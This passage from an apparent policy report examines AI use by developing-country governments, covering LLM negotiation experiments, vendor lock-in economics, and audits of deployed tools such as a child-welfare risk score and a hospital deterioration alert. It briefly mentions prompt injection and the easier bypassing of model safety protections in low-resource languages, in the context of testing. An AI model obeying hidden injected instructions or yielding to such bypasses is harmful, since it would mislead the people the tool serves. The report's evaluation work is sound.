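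People with weaker agents mostly did not notice their disadvantage. On a seven-point fairness scale with a midpoint of 4, deals by Opus agents scored 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their Haiku results. Anthropic sells both models and benefits if customers think the more expensive one is worth the price, and colleagues trading household goods are very different from trade ministries. Even so, the result is a reason to distrust satisfaction scores like those from Bonn, because negotiators can be satisfied with a tool and still get worse terms than a better one would have got them.

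In an experiment reported in *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), AI buyers and sellers haggled over consumer products. Larger models generally bargained better, but the seller's model affected the outcome much more than the buyer's. Against the same weak seller, replacing one buyer's model with another changed the average price reduction by only 2.6 percent. A better model may therefore help more in some roles than in others.

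*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compared LLM agents negotiating supply contracts, in which each side had private information, with a mathematical benchmark of perfectly rational bargainers. More capable models captured more of the possible gains and more reliably avoided contracts that left their own side worse off than no deal. For a country with little room for error, avoiding a bad agreement may matter more than getting slightly better terms.

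*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) tested AI buyers and sellers in six scenarios that varied how good each side's alternatives were and how much time pressure it faced. The agents largely ignored these differences. Weak sellers still opened with extreme demands, and agents tended to concede more from a strong position than from a weak one. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that agents could often work out what the other side wanted but did not use this knowledge to plan a sequence of concessions. Newer models may well do better, but both results are a good reason for delegations to leave the bargaining itself to people, whatever tools they use to prepare.

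In all of these experiments, AI models replace the negotiator, while TINA and the climate tools assist one. The experiments show that unequal models can produce unequal deals, but not that a diplomat with a better assistant beats a diplomat with a worse one. The gap in models between governments may also be fairly small, because a poor country's trade ministry can usually buy the same commercial model as a rich one. It is much harder for that ministry to hire economists to check the model's output.

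There is also a good argument that AI helps the smaller side more. Suppose a climate summit has 120 agenda items. A delegation of fifty can prepare for all of them without AI, so a summarising tool mainly saves it time. A delegation of two might prepare for six without the tool and perhaps eighteen with it, chosen after a quick look at all 120. This is the strongest argument for tools such as TINA, which give a small ministry analysis it would otherwise go without.

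But the two delegates would still be unprepared for 102 items and unable to attend most of the meetings. Zhuawu points out that AI does not pick up what happens on the margins of WTO negotiations, where informal contacts help build consensus. Small delegations may also lack the expertise to challenge what a tool tells them, as UN Today warns. A wrong tariff figure that someone in a delegation of fifty would catch could end up in the two-person delegation's opening statement. AI tools can probably narrow the gap in preparation when the alternative is no analysis, provided someone checks the output. No experiment has yet measured this with real delegations of different sizes.

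### Confidential positions

A delegation's most valuable information is often the worst offer it would accept. An official who types it into a commercial chatbot, perhaps to get help with a speech, gives it to the company that runs the service. That company may be based in the country the delegation is negotiating with. Zhuawu warns that opponents could intercept or exploit sensitive positions through weak cybersecurity, although he gives no example of this happening.

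Storing the data at home may not solve the problem. *AI's Political Impact* notes that the laws of a cloud provider's home country can reach data held abroad, for example in serious criminal investigations. The Bonn program also relied on an outside company. An OpenAI manager said ComplexChaos used OpenAI's models. Ordinary searches can be revealing too, because anyone who could see an official's settings in TINA would learn which products the country cares about.

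A sensible rule is to separate public material from secret material. Published treaties and UN decisions can go into almost any tool. Draft positions and instructions from the capital belong on machines the delegation controls, where it can run an open-weight model. However, a model small enough for a ministry's own computer will usually be weaker than the best commercial service, and the bargaining experiments suggest that weaker models can produce worse results. A delegation may reasonably accept that risk for its most sensitive work.

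Confidentiality also limits the information available to the tools. Most WTO negotiating documents are restricted, so a model trained on public sources is unlikely to have current information about the talks. Officials have to supply it themselves, and they expose more of it as they type in more.

### Who takes part in talks about AI

Most developing countries are absent from much of the negotiation between governments about AI itself. More than 100 countries have no part in forums such as the G7 and G20 summits, where governments discuss AI, according to Claire Melamed of the United Nations Foundation in Devex's *Mind the AI gap*. African Union members have an indirect voice in the G20 through the Union's seat. Okolo and Raji (2026) write in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* that the EU's AI Act and the OECD's AI principles are gaining influence worldwide, although most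 countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania had no part in writing them.

The number of meetings is itself a burden. South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) lists AI events by the G7, the G20, the BRICS group of emerging economies, UN agencies and others, on top of a separate series of AI summits that began in Britain in 2023 and reached New Delhi in February 2026. Governments need people to prepare for and travel to each new forum, which is hardest for those with the fewest officials.

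Every state has a seat at the United Nations. The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance brought governments, companies, academics and civil society groups to Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026). The UN technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, said in Devex's *UN tech envoy talks AI governance and the private sector* that the UN's scientific panel on AI has a roughly equal balance of members from richer and poorer regions. The AI for Good Global Commission, which the UN also launched in July, is less balanced. Its more than 40 members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and ZTE, but Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations bring the world together on AI?* reports that none are from civil society or academia.

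Developing countries had seats in the negotiations that created the panel, but this did not guarantee that they got what they wanted. The Group of 77, their main bloc, wanted the panel to be able to commission studies where knowledge was lacking, particularly about developing countries. The panel's mandate is instead to synthesise existing research, which could leave it with little to report on countries where few researchers have worked.

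Tony Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI and described the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to have a larger part in nominating experts to the UN's AI panel and a loose link to the panel so they could give it administrative guidance. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides agreed that the panel should be independent of large technology companies, yet four of its 40 members have their main jobs at such companies in the United States. Governments could not agree on detailed working rules, so they adopted a vague resolution.

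Better analysis would probably not have resolved this, because the two sides wanted different things. Oweke also describes a problem that more expertise could have eased. UN agencies compete for shrinking donor money, and some of them lobby governments to take positions that would strengthen the agencies' mandates, or base their advice on self-serving readings of the rules. Small delegations often depend on the UN for procedural advice, and a delegation without its own lawyer would struggle to tell when that advice served the agency giving it.

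## How dependence on outside vendors weakens a government's position

A ministry can come to rely on the company that supplies its AI tools, and after a few years it may find that it cannot afford to leave. The company can then worsen its terms and still keep the ministry as a customer.

### How the vendor gains leverage

A vendor knows more about its product than a government buyer does, and the buyer has few independent sources to check the vendor's claims against. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) counted fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of AI systems in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia over the past decade. Their organisation, Eticas, conducts such audits and would benefit from more demand for them. But even a count several times higher would be well below the 234 public-sector algorithms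 that researchers have documented in Latin America alone.

The tool then becomes part of daily work. Nurses learn which of its warnings to take seriously, clinics redesign their intake forms around it, and an engineer connects it to the drug-stock database. The World Bank points out that the interaction logs, settings and connections that build up this way make a system useful but also harder to leave. A ministry therefore can't avoid lock-in just by choosing good tools, since a good tool will accumulate more of these connections than a bad one.

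Much of this can happen before anyone signs a contract. Low-cost pilots, vendor partnerships and donor-funded packages do not pass through normal procurement, so officials have in effect already chosen the vendor by the time a formal contract arrives, the Bank warns. Similarly, Robert Opp, the UNDP's chief digital officer, writes in a foreword to the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) that AI rarely enters government through one national decision in the countries where UNDP works. Instead, it builds up through purchases, vendor platforms and office software, often outside the reach of the rules on AI.

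By now, leaving the vendor would be expensive. The ministry would have to export its records, rebuild the connections, retrain the nurses and probably run two tools side by side for some months. The vendor can therefore do things that would have lost it the deal two years earlier, such as raising the price, answering complaints more slowly, giving less notice before it changes the model, or asking for the right to train on patients' conversations.

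The World Bank says vendors' leverage "compounds" as AI systems become embedded in workflows, because a few vendors control key infrastructure and know more about what works. One reason the leverage grows is that the vendor keeps learning about the ministry, which gains experience with no other vendor. The current vendor can use two years of consultations in the northern language to improve its chatbot, while a rival that has never worked in the country has no comparable data.

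Free access can strengthen the vendor in the same way. According to the Bank, a provider that charges nothing still gains user data that it can use to refine its models, and it can tie customers to its platform and perhaps charge them later. Better models attract more users, who supply more data, which makes it harder for newcomers to catch up.

Vendors' leverage also affects regulation. The World Bank argues that high switching costs give governments reason to believe a company might withdraw over an unwelcome rule, even if it never threatens to. Deliveroo, a British food delivery company, left Spain after a 2021 law required platforms to treat couriers as employees. Diners could order from other companies, but a health ministry whose clinics all use one symptom checker would have to think much harder before imposing a rule the vendor disliked.

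### What the vendor can charge

Switching costs let a vendor charge more than a rival for a product that is no better, as an invented example shows. Suppose the ministry's free period has ended and a rival offers an equally good symptom checker for $300,000 a year, but moving to it would cost $600,000 once. Over five years, the ministry would pay $2.1 million if it switched (five times $300,000, plus $600,000), the same as if it stayed and paid the present vendor $420,000 a year. The present vendor can therefore charge up to $120,000 a year more than its rival before switching would save the ministry money.

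If the ministry instead has staff who understand how the tool connects to its other systems, and those connections use open interfaces (published specifications that any company can build to), moving costs only $100,000. Leaving would cost $1.6 million over five years, and the ceiling on the present vendor's price falls to $320,000 a year. In general, the ceiling is the rival's yearly price plus the switching cost divided by the number of years over which the ministry can spread it.

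| Rival's yearly price | Cost of switching | Years | Most the present vendor can charge per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | $600,000 | 5 | $420,000 |
| $300,000 | $100,000 | 5 | $320,000 |
| $300,000 | $600,000 | 2 | $600,000 |
| $200,000 | $600,000 | 5 | $320,000 |

How long a ministry's funding lasts strongly affects what a vendor can charge. If the money comes from a project that ends in two years, the vendor can charge twice as much as its rival.

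The terms can also worsen without a price rise. The World Bank reports that the cost of processing a million tokens, or word fragments, fell from about $20 in late 2022 to $0.07 by late 2024 for models about as capable as GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT. If such savings let the rival cut its price from $300,000 to $200,000, the present vendor could keep charging $300,000 without losing the ministry. The ministry would then be overpaying by $100,000 a year with no change in its budget.

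In this example, staff and open interfaces reduce the most the vendor can charge by $100,000 a year, so the ministry could spend up to $500,000 on them over five years without losing money. This assumes that the vendor would otherwise charge as much as it could. A vendor might charge less to protect its reputation or to win business from other ministries.

The calculation also assumes that the ministry knows the rival's tool is equally good. If the ministry has nobody who can test the tool, it cannot know this. Even if the rival offered the tool for free, the ministry could not tell whether the new chatbot would recognise an emergency described in the northern language, and no saving would excuse an official who moved patients to a tool that missed such emergencies. The present vendor knows that the ministry cannot credibly threaten to switch at any price, so it has no reason to respond to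 the rival's offer.

The ministry can still judge a telephone line staffed by its own nurses, but that option costs more. If the nurses would do the job equally well for $900,000 a year, the vendor can charge at least that much before the ministry would save money by switching. Having one person who can test the rival properly lowers the vendor's maximum price to $420,000, a bigger reduction than open interfaces provide.

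### What governments have signed

Public evidence from poorer countries covers the early stages of this process much better than the last one. There is no well-documented case of an AI company raising a poor country's price after a free period. Most of the agreements are too recent for that to have happened, and their prices are rarely public.

Rwanda, for example, signed a three-year memorandum of understanding with Anthropic in February 2026, covering health, education and the public sector. Government developers receive training, access to Claude and Claude Code (a tool for writing software), and credits, which are prepaid allowances for using the company's models. George (2026), in *Without an Exit Plan, AI Partnerships Risk Becoming the New Tied Aid*, notes that the public announcement does not specify how the agreement handles data, what the service will cost once the credits run out,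 or what rights Rwanda has to leave. The agreement itself may cover all of these, but outsiders can't check.

The difficulty of switching away from Claude would depend on what the developers build. An ordinary program written with the help of Claude Code would keep running if the government stopped using Claude, but a service that sends each citizen's question to Claude would need a new model and would have to be tested again.

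Rwanda is also the first country in Horizon1000, a $50 million programme in which the Gates Foundation and the American company OpenAI plan to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary health clinics in Africa by 2028. The country therefore has two large AI suppliers, OpenAI and Anthropic, but they aren't interchangeable, because a clinic tool built on OpenAI's models and a developer's assistant from Anthropic do different jobs.

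The clearest case of a lost service is Babyl, a telemedicine provider in Rwanda whose British parent went bankrupt. A government that depends on one supplier can suffer from the supplier's financial failure as well as from its bargaining power.

Health data have also become part of the bargain in agreements between governments. By August 2026, 34 countries had signed health agreements with the United States, according to a letter from US senators that George cites. Kenya's five-year framework is worth about $2.5 billion, including up to $1.6 billion in American support. It provides for sharing aggregated health data and for American access to Kenyan health information systems. In October the Court of Appeal temporarily allowed the government to proceed while a legal challenge to the framework and its data provisions continued.

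Uganda's agreement, which George also describes, goes further. It gives US officials direct, real-time access to nine of the country's health databases for seven years. One of them manages patients' electronic medical records, although the agreement requires shared data to be in aggregate form without personal identifiers. The senators asked whether American companies could obtain such data, including to train AI models, and no public answer has appeared. A State Department spokesperson said that the agreements pass no information that could identify a person to the US government or to American companies. That leaves open whether companies could obtain aggregated data without names, which can still be useful to them.

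These contracts show how hard it can be for a government to refuse a data clause when the same contract funds a large part of its health budget. They are not contracts for AI tools, and there is no evidence that an AI company has used the data.

Governments have more power over vendors they don't yet depend on. The World Bank reports that the Philippines blocked Grok, xAI's chatbot, over sexually explicit AI-generated content until stronger safeguards were in place. The block probably caused the government little disruption, since its clinics and tax offices did not depend on Grok.

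Bargaining power can also shift towards governments over time. A company that has built a data centre cannot move it, so the host country can later raise taxes or change the rules, a pattern economists call the obsolescing bargain. A vendor that sells access to a model over the internet may have no buildings in the country, in which case the ministry is the side with an investment it can't take elsewhere.

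Weak bargaining power may help explain why AI rules in poorer regions are often voluntary. Adams and colleagues found that where countries in the Global South had an active AI framework in a policy area, it was binding in 22 percent of cases, compared with 58 percent in the Global North. In another foreword to the index, Vilas Dhar, the president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, argues that these governments have the legal skill but must regulate technologies they depend on and cannot yet replace. The figures are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it, because part of the gap reflects one unusually broad law, the EU's AI Act, which accounts for about two-thirds of the enforceable protections that countries have gained since the index's first edition.

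### Credits from Anthropic and the Gates Foundation

Donated access is the hardest kind of dependence to judge, because the recipient gets something valuable and the donor may mean well. The largest recent example involving a single AI company is the partnership Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced in May 2026. Anthropic describes it as a four-year, $200 million commitment of grants, Claude credits and technical support for programmes in health, education and economic mobility. The largest part will go towards health in low- and middle-income countries, where the partners plan to help health ministries use data to assign staff, manage supplies and detect outbreaks.

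The foundation is providing grants and expertise, and Anthropic's half consists of credits and technical support, according to George. A ministry could spend a cash grant on any company's model, but it can spend Claude credits only on Claude.

Both partners present much of the work as public goods that anyone can use. Anthropic plans to release datasets on local crops, benchmarks of how well models do particular jobs, and other materials. Janet Zhou, a director at the foundation, told the Reuters reporter Dastin that this focus came partly from governments' fears "around proprietary lock-in and sovereignty". AI systems have performed poorly in dozens of African languages, and Zhou said the partners want to publish better language data to improve models across the industry.

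George argues that free credits for one supplier steer institutions towards it, and that the routines, skills and running costs they leave behind make switching steadily harder. She acknowledges that a ministry can still use another model. She compares the credits with tied aid, in which donor countries required recipients to spend the money on the donor's goods and services. The OECD has estimated that tying can add 15 to 30 percent to a project's cost. No comparable estimate exists for AI credits, and the comparison is imperfect because nobody has to buy anything when the credits end.

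George suggests judging such partnerships by whether the datasets, interfaces and workflows stay useful after a ministry changes provider. The Anthropic partnership would probably get a mixed result. A public collection of recorded Hausa speech or a public benchmark would help Anthropic's competitors as much as Anthropic. The partners also plan to build connectors, which give Claude direct access to other platforms and tools. A rival could use a connector built to an open standard, but a ministry would have to replace one that works only with Claude. Officials would also have spent up to four years learning how to use one model. The partnership could therefore make changing providers easier in some ways and harder in others, and the net effect will depend on technical choices that the announcement does not cover.

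The Gates Foundation works with several AI companies, which partly answers the charge that it concentrates services on one company's model. It works with OpenAI on Horizon1000, and in September 2026 it brought together Anthropic, Google, the OpenAI Foundation and dozens of other organisations to improve language data for AI, according to ABC News' *Gates Foundation launches coalition for more representative language data sets for AI* (2026). It plans to spend at least $1 billion on AI over two years, as Bishop reported in *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health* (2026). But if each project arrives with its own model, a ministry still can't choose between vendors.

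Donors could also help ministries compare offers. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that no major funder of important AI systems in the Global South requires independent evaluation as a condition of funding. Some funders do pay for it, though. The Gates Foundation, the Novo Nordisk Foundation and Wellcome have put $60 million into locally led evaluations of AI health tools to help governments find out which ones work, according to the Gates Foundation's *Philanthropic Partnership Backs Country-Led Research to Guide the Use of AI* (2026). A ministry that received test results for two competing symptom checkers would gain an outside option even without its own testers. It would gain much less if the evaluators tested only the tool it already used.

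### What refusing would cost

Governments accept these arrangements for good reasons. Foreign tools are often the best available, and the World Bank does not want governments to limit access to them. Governments also accept them because they lack staff. Sub-Saharan Africa is short of nearly 6 million health workers, and Rwanda has one for every 1,000 patients, less than a quarter of the World Health Organization's shortage threshold.

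allAfrica's *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap* (2026) reports Gates's argument that bringing AI to Africa only after richer countries have benefited would deepen global health inequalities. Rinaldi's *Bill Gates scommette un miliardo di dollari sull'IA per salvare la salute* (2026) reports the Gates Foundation's claim that one AI tool raised diagnostic accuracy by 16 percent in several Kenyan clinics. The foundation supports this work, and the figure comes without details of how it was measured. If it is roughly right, a ministry that waited three years for a domestic equivalent would leave many patients misdiagnosed in the meantime.

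In the invented ministry's case, too, refusing the tool would cost more than lock-in. Suppose the symptom checker is worth $1 million a year to the country in avoided journeys and earlier treatment. At $420,000, the ministry pays $120,000 more than it would with a free choice of vendor, but refusing the tool would mean losing a net benefit of $580,000, almost five times as much.

Depending on a foreign supplier is risky when a government cannot check the product or replace the supplier. Most countries import medicines, and a ministry that buys a common painkiller abroad is in little danger, because many factories make the same tablet and a laboratory can check it. For many AI tools, the ministry has no equivalent laboratory and no second supplier whose product fits its systems.

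Some commitment to a supplier can even help. A vendor has little reason to spend money collecting speech in the northern language if it expects to lose the contract next year, but it might do so if it expects to stay for five years. A ministry that insisted on being able to leave at any moment could end up with a generic product.

Cuts in foreign aid make this choice harder. The foundation's chief executive, Mark Suzman, told Bishop that gains from AI cannot make up for the billions that governments have cut from global health. The cuts also weaken a ministry's position against vendors, because without money for nurses it cannot fall back on a telephone line staffed by them.

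### Several suppliers or more ownership

Governments that want to reduce dependence can try to keep several suppliers available or own more of the system themselves. The World Bank prefers several suppliers and recommends having more than one in each layer of the technology where possible, making sure their products work together, and using open-weight models as a further check on dependence. It also notes that no frontier model is best at every task and that relative quality and cost keep changing, so a ministry tied to one model will sometimes be using a worse or more expensive one than it could.

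The Bank regards full ownership as a potential "development trap". Countries that build their own data centres still need foreign chips and software. They may also face local opposition, as in the Malaysian state of Johor, where residents are protesting against the rapid growth of data centres. A company can respond by building elsewhere, but a government that has promised a national system cannot. AI is cheaper at scale, so each country that builds its own version pays more for it and leaves a smaller shared market for the others, which hurts small countries most.

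The best argument for ownership is that a government's suppliers may not be independent of each other. A ministry that has contracts with three American companies is protected if one of them raises its price or goes bankrupt, but a change in American law or a dispute with the American government could affect all three at once. Adding a Chinese supplier reduces that risk but may bring political pressure of its own. The World Bank concedes that some choke points would remain under its approach. A small country may not have several suppliers to choose from, since adapting a product to one more language may not be worth a vendor's time.

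India's experience suggests that a government can own the part of a system that makes suppliers replaceable. Its Unified Payments Interface is a public system on which private companies build their own payment services. It handled about 70 percent of the country's digital payments by volume in the 2023–24 financial year and more than 12 billion transactions in December 2023. The Bank credits the system's open design with preventing the lock-in to private platforms that is common in other countries. The invented health ministry could similarly own the patient records, the interface through which any chatbot reads them and the cases it uses to test each new tool, while renting the chatbot.

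Switching providers is easier for payments than for medical advice, though. A transfer either arrives or it doesn't, so customers can change apps without anyone testing the new one. Two chatbots can connect to the same records and still give very different advice, so a replacement has to be tested.

Owning more of its technology does not automatically put a government in control. In Indonesia, officials rigged the tender for a temporary national data centre in favour of Lintasarta, part of a telecommunications group that operates in the country. The state lost an estimated 140.8 billion rupiah, even though the centre was national infrastructure. Singapore's SEA-LION project began by training language models for Southeast Asia from scratch, then switched to customising existing models when better open ones appeared. Even a rich state with strong engineers found that building everything was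 not the best use of them. The World Bank sees an advantage in Singapore's modest start, which let it change course without much loss.

Keeping several suppliers ready also takes money and staff, because someone has to connect and test each one. In the invented example, a tested alternative that cuts the switching cost from $600,000 to $100,000 saves at most $100,000 a year. If keeping it ready costs more than that, the ministry would be better off paying the present vendor's higher price, unless it also needs protection against a sudden closure. The World Bank wants governments to be able to switch suppliers for high-stakes systems, meaning those that check identity, decide who qualifies for benefits, or provide security. It worries much less about tools that draft documents. A ministry with one tester should probably have that person examine a second symptom checker before a second program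 for writing letters.

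## Testing whether a tool works where it will be used

Much of a tester's job is reading a few performance figures correctly and asking where they came from. A system that scored children for risk in a Latin American country shows why this matters. The auditing organisation Eticas examined it in 2019 and 2020 for the ministry in charge of social and family policy. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report the results without naming the country.

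The model used 280 variables from seven administrative sources, including census, school and criminal records, covering 3.9 million children. Every month it gave child welfare offices in pilot municipalities a list of children to prioritise and suggested an alert for those with scores in the top 5 percent.

### Why a score of 0.94 misleads

The model's headline result was an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.94. AUC measures how well a model ranks people. An AUC of 0.94 means that if one child who turned out to be a real case and one who did not are picked at random, the model gives the real case the higher score 94 times out of 100. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

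A caseworker who receives an alert needs other figures, including the detection rate and the base rate. For this model, a real case was a child who entered a protection programme that separated them from their family. The detection rate, the share of real cases that the tool flags, was 73 percent. The base rate, the share of real cases among everyone the tool scores, was about 3 in 1,000.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard give these rates but not the numbers of children. The counts below come from applying the rates to all 3.9 million children, assuming alerts for the top 5 percent nationwide. The pilot covered fewer children, but the proportions would be similar.

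| Group | Calculation | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 0.3 percent of 3.9 million | 11,700 |
| Flagged by the model | 5 percent of 3.9 million | 195,000 |
| Real cases flagged | 73 percent of 11,700 | about 8,500 |
| Real cases missed | 11,700 minus 8,500 | about 3,200 |
| Flagged, but not real cases | 195,000 minus 8,500 | about 186,500 |

Only 8,500 of the 195,000 flags are right, or about 4 in 100. A caseworker who reads 0.94 as "94 percent accurate" could wrongly treat a flagged family as almost certainly dangerous, or a child without a flag as safe. Eticas recommended telling caseworkers the detection rate instead.

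The model is still much better than chance. Choosing 195,000 children at random would find about 585 real cases, and the model finds roughly 15 times as many. It could help an office decide which files to read first, but it would be a very poor basis for removing a child from home.

AUC does not show how many flags are false alarms because it does not depend on the base rate. If the model made mistakes at the same rates as before, raising the share of children who were real cases from 3% to 30% would raise the share of flags that were right from 32% to 87%, but the AUC would stay at 0.94. A vendor that tested its tool in a specialist hospital, where many patients are seriously ill, can therefore report accurate figures that badly mislead someone buying the tool for a village clinic.

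Buyers in rich countries have had similar problems. In 2017 Epic, an American maker of hospital software, launched a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. From 2021, outside investigators found that the tool raised many false alarms and was worse than reported at distinguishing patients who would develop sepsis from those who would not (as measured by AUC), according to *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024).

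### What the model learned, and from whom

Officials described the child-welfare score as a measure of a child's vulnerability. But no database records vulnerability directly, so the developers tried five measurable substitutes and chose entry into a separation programme because the model could predict it best. Many children suffer serious abuse without entering such a programme, because it is full, a judge decides otherwise or the agency never hears of them. The model therefore identified children who resembled the agency's past cases. An official can discover this without any mathematics by asking what event the training data recorded.

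The developers had also left out of training and testing all children aged 16 and 17, and those for whom information about their parents was missing. The system still scored these children every month, but neither the AUC nor the detection rate measures how well it did so.

Eticas then compared groups and found that indigenous children received higher predicted risk than others (1.0 against 0.78 on the auditors' scale), even though the developers had deliberately excluded indigenous status from the model. Other variables, such as a child's municipality and household income, may be linked to indigenous status and can carry much of the same information. Excluding indigenous status also made the difference harder to monitor. Eticas recommended recording indigenous and migrant status for evaluation only.

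Family history and poverty affected the risk scores too. If the agency had already dealt with one of a child's relatives, the model was nearly nine times as likely to rate that child as high-risk. Scores rose as parents' education and the municipality's income fell, and Eticas concluded that the model was in practice a poverty detector.

A model may be right to score one group higher than another, since children from poor families may really enter separation programmes more often. A lower score may also reflect missing data. Children with national citizenship were predicted to be at high risk 1.62 times as often as foreign children, but many migrant children had no national identification number, so the records probably missed them. To tell real differences from errors, testers have to compare predictions with outcomes separately for each group.

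Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, and the institutions that commissioned it never published it. Outsiders cannot find out whether the ministry changed anything.

### Comparing errors between groups

Eticas made such a comparison for Robot Laura, a system that warns Brazilian hospital staff when a patient is likely to deteriorate. By 2021 the system had processed more than 8.6 million patient visits. Its developers trained it to predict death in hospital from a patient's last five sets of vital signs. The full audit, the Inter-American Development Bank's *Robô Laura* (2021), compared the system's predictions with the outcomes in 2,874 records from one hospital.

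| Patients | Flagged | Flagged and died | Share of flags that were right | Deaths | Deaths missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men 18–39 | 28 | 19 | 68% | 20 | 1 |
| Women 18–39 | 28 | 11 | 39% | 12 | 1 |
| Men 40–59 | 102 | 58 | 57% | 60 | 2 |
| Women 40–59 | 114 | 48 | 42% | 52 | 4 |
| Men 60 and over | 290 | 146 | 50% | 155 | 9 |
| Women 60 and over | 256 | 116 | 45% | 122 | 6 |

About half of all alerts were false alarms, because the system is designed to predict roughly twice as many deaths as occur. This can be sensible when a false alarm takes a nurse a few minutes and a missed patient may die. The threshold for an alert depended mainly on how many alerts staff could handle. A patient just below it was in almost the same danger as one just above it, and the auditors recommended explaining this to the medical team.

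The auditors concluded that Robot Laura underestimates the risk for women aged 18 to 39, and they recommended warning hospital staff. The counts only weakly support this. Of the 28 young women it flagged, 17 were false alarms, and it overstated risk more often for young women than for young men. The evidence of underestimation is that it missed 1 of 12 deaths among young women and 1 of 20 among young men. Among all patients aged 18 to 59, it missed 5 of 64 deaths among women and 3 of 80 among men, a difference that chance could easily produce.

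Warning staff takes little effort, so the recommendation may still be sensible. But the test should be repeated with more records from more hospitals before anyone changes the model. The audit's summary reports the same result as a "disparity" of 1.43, which sounds much firmer than a result that depends on one patient. Testers should always ask for the counts behind a ratio.

### Lighter checks, and how few there are

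Eticas also carried out thirteen shorter assessments between 2022 and 2026 with FAIR Forward, a programme of the German development agency GIZ. The tools included a landslide warning system in Rwanda, a chatbot for finding government services in Kenya and a program in Uganda that estimates coffee yields from photographs. The developers shared documents, code and data, answered a survey, and went through the main risks with Eticas and local experts.

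Eticas examined most of the tools early in their development, when changes are easier to make. It advised the Ugandan team to balance the number of women and men in its training data and to anonymise farmers' records before publishing any. A platform giving farming advice in Kenya and India already checked its answers against a set of test questions, but it had no plan for handling AI incidents and no structured defence against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the model inside ordinary text.

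Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that Eticas found material risks in all thirteen tools, but they do not report how many teams fixed them. The assessments did not measure error rates as the Robot Laura audit did, but they show that developers in poorer countries will cooperate with outside reviewers when a funder arranges it.

Few other tools have had even this much scrutiny. Galdon Clavell and Magaard counted fewer than twenty published audits and assessments in a decade. They included independent work that examined the training data, model behaviour or effects of a specific tool in use or close to it, and documented the findings. They excluded journalism, advocacy, policy surveys and national readiness rankings.

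In one case, a lawsuit led to court-ordered examinations of a facial recognition system in Buenos Aires. The law allowed the system to search only for people on a list of fugitives, but the examinations found that it had been used to search for more than 15,000 people who were not on the list. In Salta, Argentina, university researchers reconstructed the published method behind a system for predicting adolescent pregnancy and found contaminated training data. Three Indian audits examined commercial face and speech recognition services, not government systems. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found no fully published audit of a deployed system in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean.

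The total depends on how one counts. GobLab, a Chilean university laboratory, has assessed more than a dozen public-sector models and published short case summaries. Counting each of these separately, along with the thirteen GIZ assessments, would bring the total above thirty. Under the strictest definition, the estimate is about ten to fifteen.

The paper comes from Eticas, which sells audits and so also has an interest in the result. Galdon Clavell is president of the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors, and the paper argues that the shortage comes from a lack of funding for such work. Audits that ministries commissioned and kept private would not appear in the count, and Eticas has two of these. But the paper lists its cases and rules, so others can add what it missed. Some tools are also closed to outsiders. Amnesty International tried to audit a welfare system in the Indian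 state of Telangana and could not get access. A purchase contract can prevent this by requiring access for auditors.

### Testing in the languages people speak

Anyone testing a chatbot also has to check whether it understands people. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) compares language models' performance in English with their average performance across 14 African languages. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from GPT-4.1, a commercial OpenAI model, and Gemma 3, an open-weight Google model.

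| Task | GPT-4.1, English | GPT-4.1, African languages | Gemma 3, English | Gemma 3, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working out what a user wants | 88 | 84 | 80 | 55 |
| Understanding a written passage | 74 | 65 | 93 | 62 |
| Answering knowledge questions | 71 | 60 | 74 | 44 |
| Solving maths problems | 82 | 60 | 88 | 48 |

None of these tasks uses real questions from citizens to a public service. The closest task is working out what a user wants, since a government chatbot has to recognise that someone is asking about a birth certificate before it can help. GPT-4.1 lost only 3 points on that task, while Gemma 3, an open-weight model, lost 24. A ministry that chooses an open-weight model to keep patients' conversations on its own machines may get one that understands them less well. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones probably do better. A model can also fail in one language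 and still have a good average across all 14.

Some published scores are suspiciously low. In the same comparison, a Llama model answered 11 percent of the English knowledge questions correctly, when guessing among the four possible answers would get about 25 percent. The testing software probably misread the model's answers. A tester who sees a score worse than guessing should check the test before concluding that the tool performs badly.

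Many languages have no ready-made test. FLORES-200, a widely used set of translated sentences, covers 57 of the more than 2,000 languages spoken in Africa. *Nsanku* (2026), a project of the Ghana NLP initiative, is the first large evaluation of AI translation across 43 Ghanaian languages, most of which had no public test before. Translation scores help in choosing a model, but a health ministry still has to test whether its chatbot recognises how people in the north describe chest pain.

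The most useful test is a set of questions written by native speakers. Questions translated from English tend to keep English phrasing, tidy grammar and medical words that few patients use. Real messages may mix two languages, leave out accent marks or describe an illness by its local name. According to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a November 2026 brief from the UN's scientific panel on AI recommends evaluation sets developed with native speakers. The panel also found that people can bypass a model's safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data.

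UNDP's *Building Safer AI for All Languages* describes a similar weakness and adds that using AI in such languages can cost up to five times as much as in English. One reason is that vendors often charge by the token, and models tend to split less common languages into more tokens. To check for the weakness, the test set should include dangerous questions, such as a patient asking how many malaria tablets to take at once to get better faster. The tester asks each question in English and in the northern language, compares the warnings and records the cost of each conversation.

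### Who judges the advice

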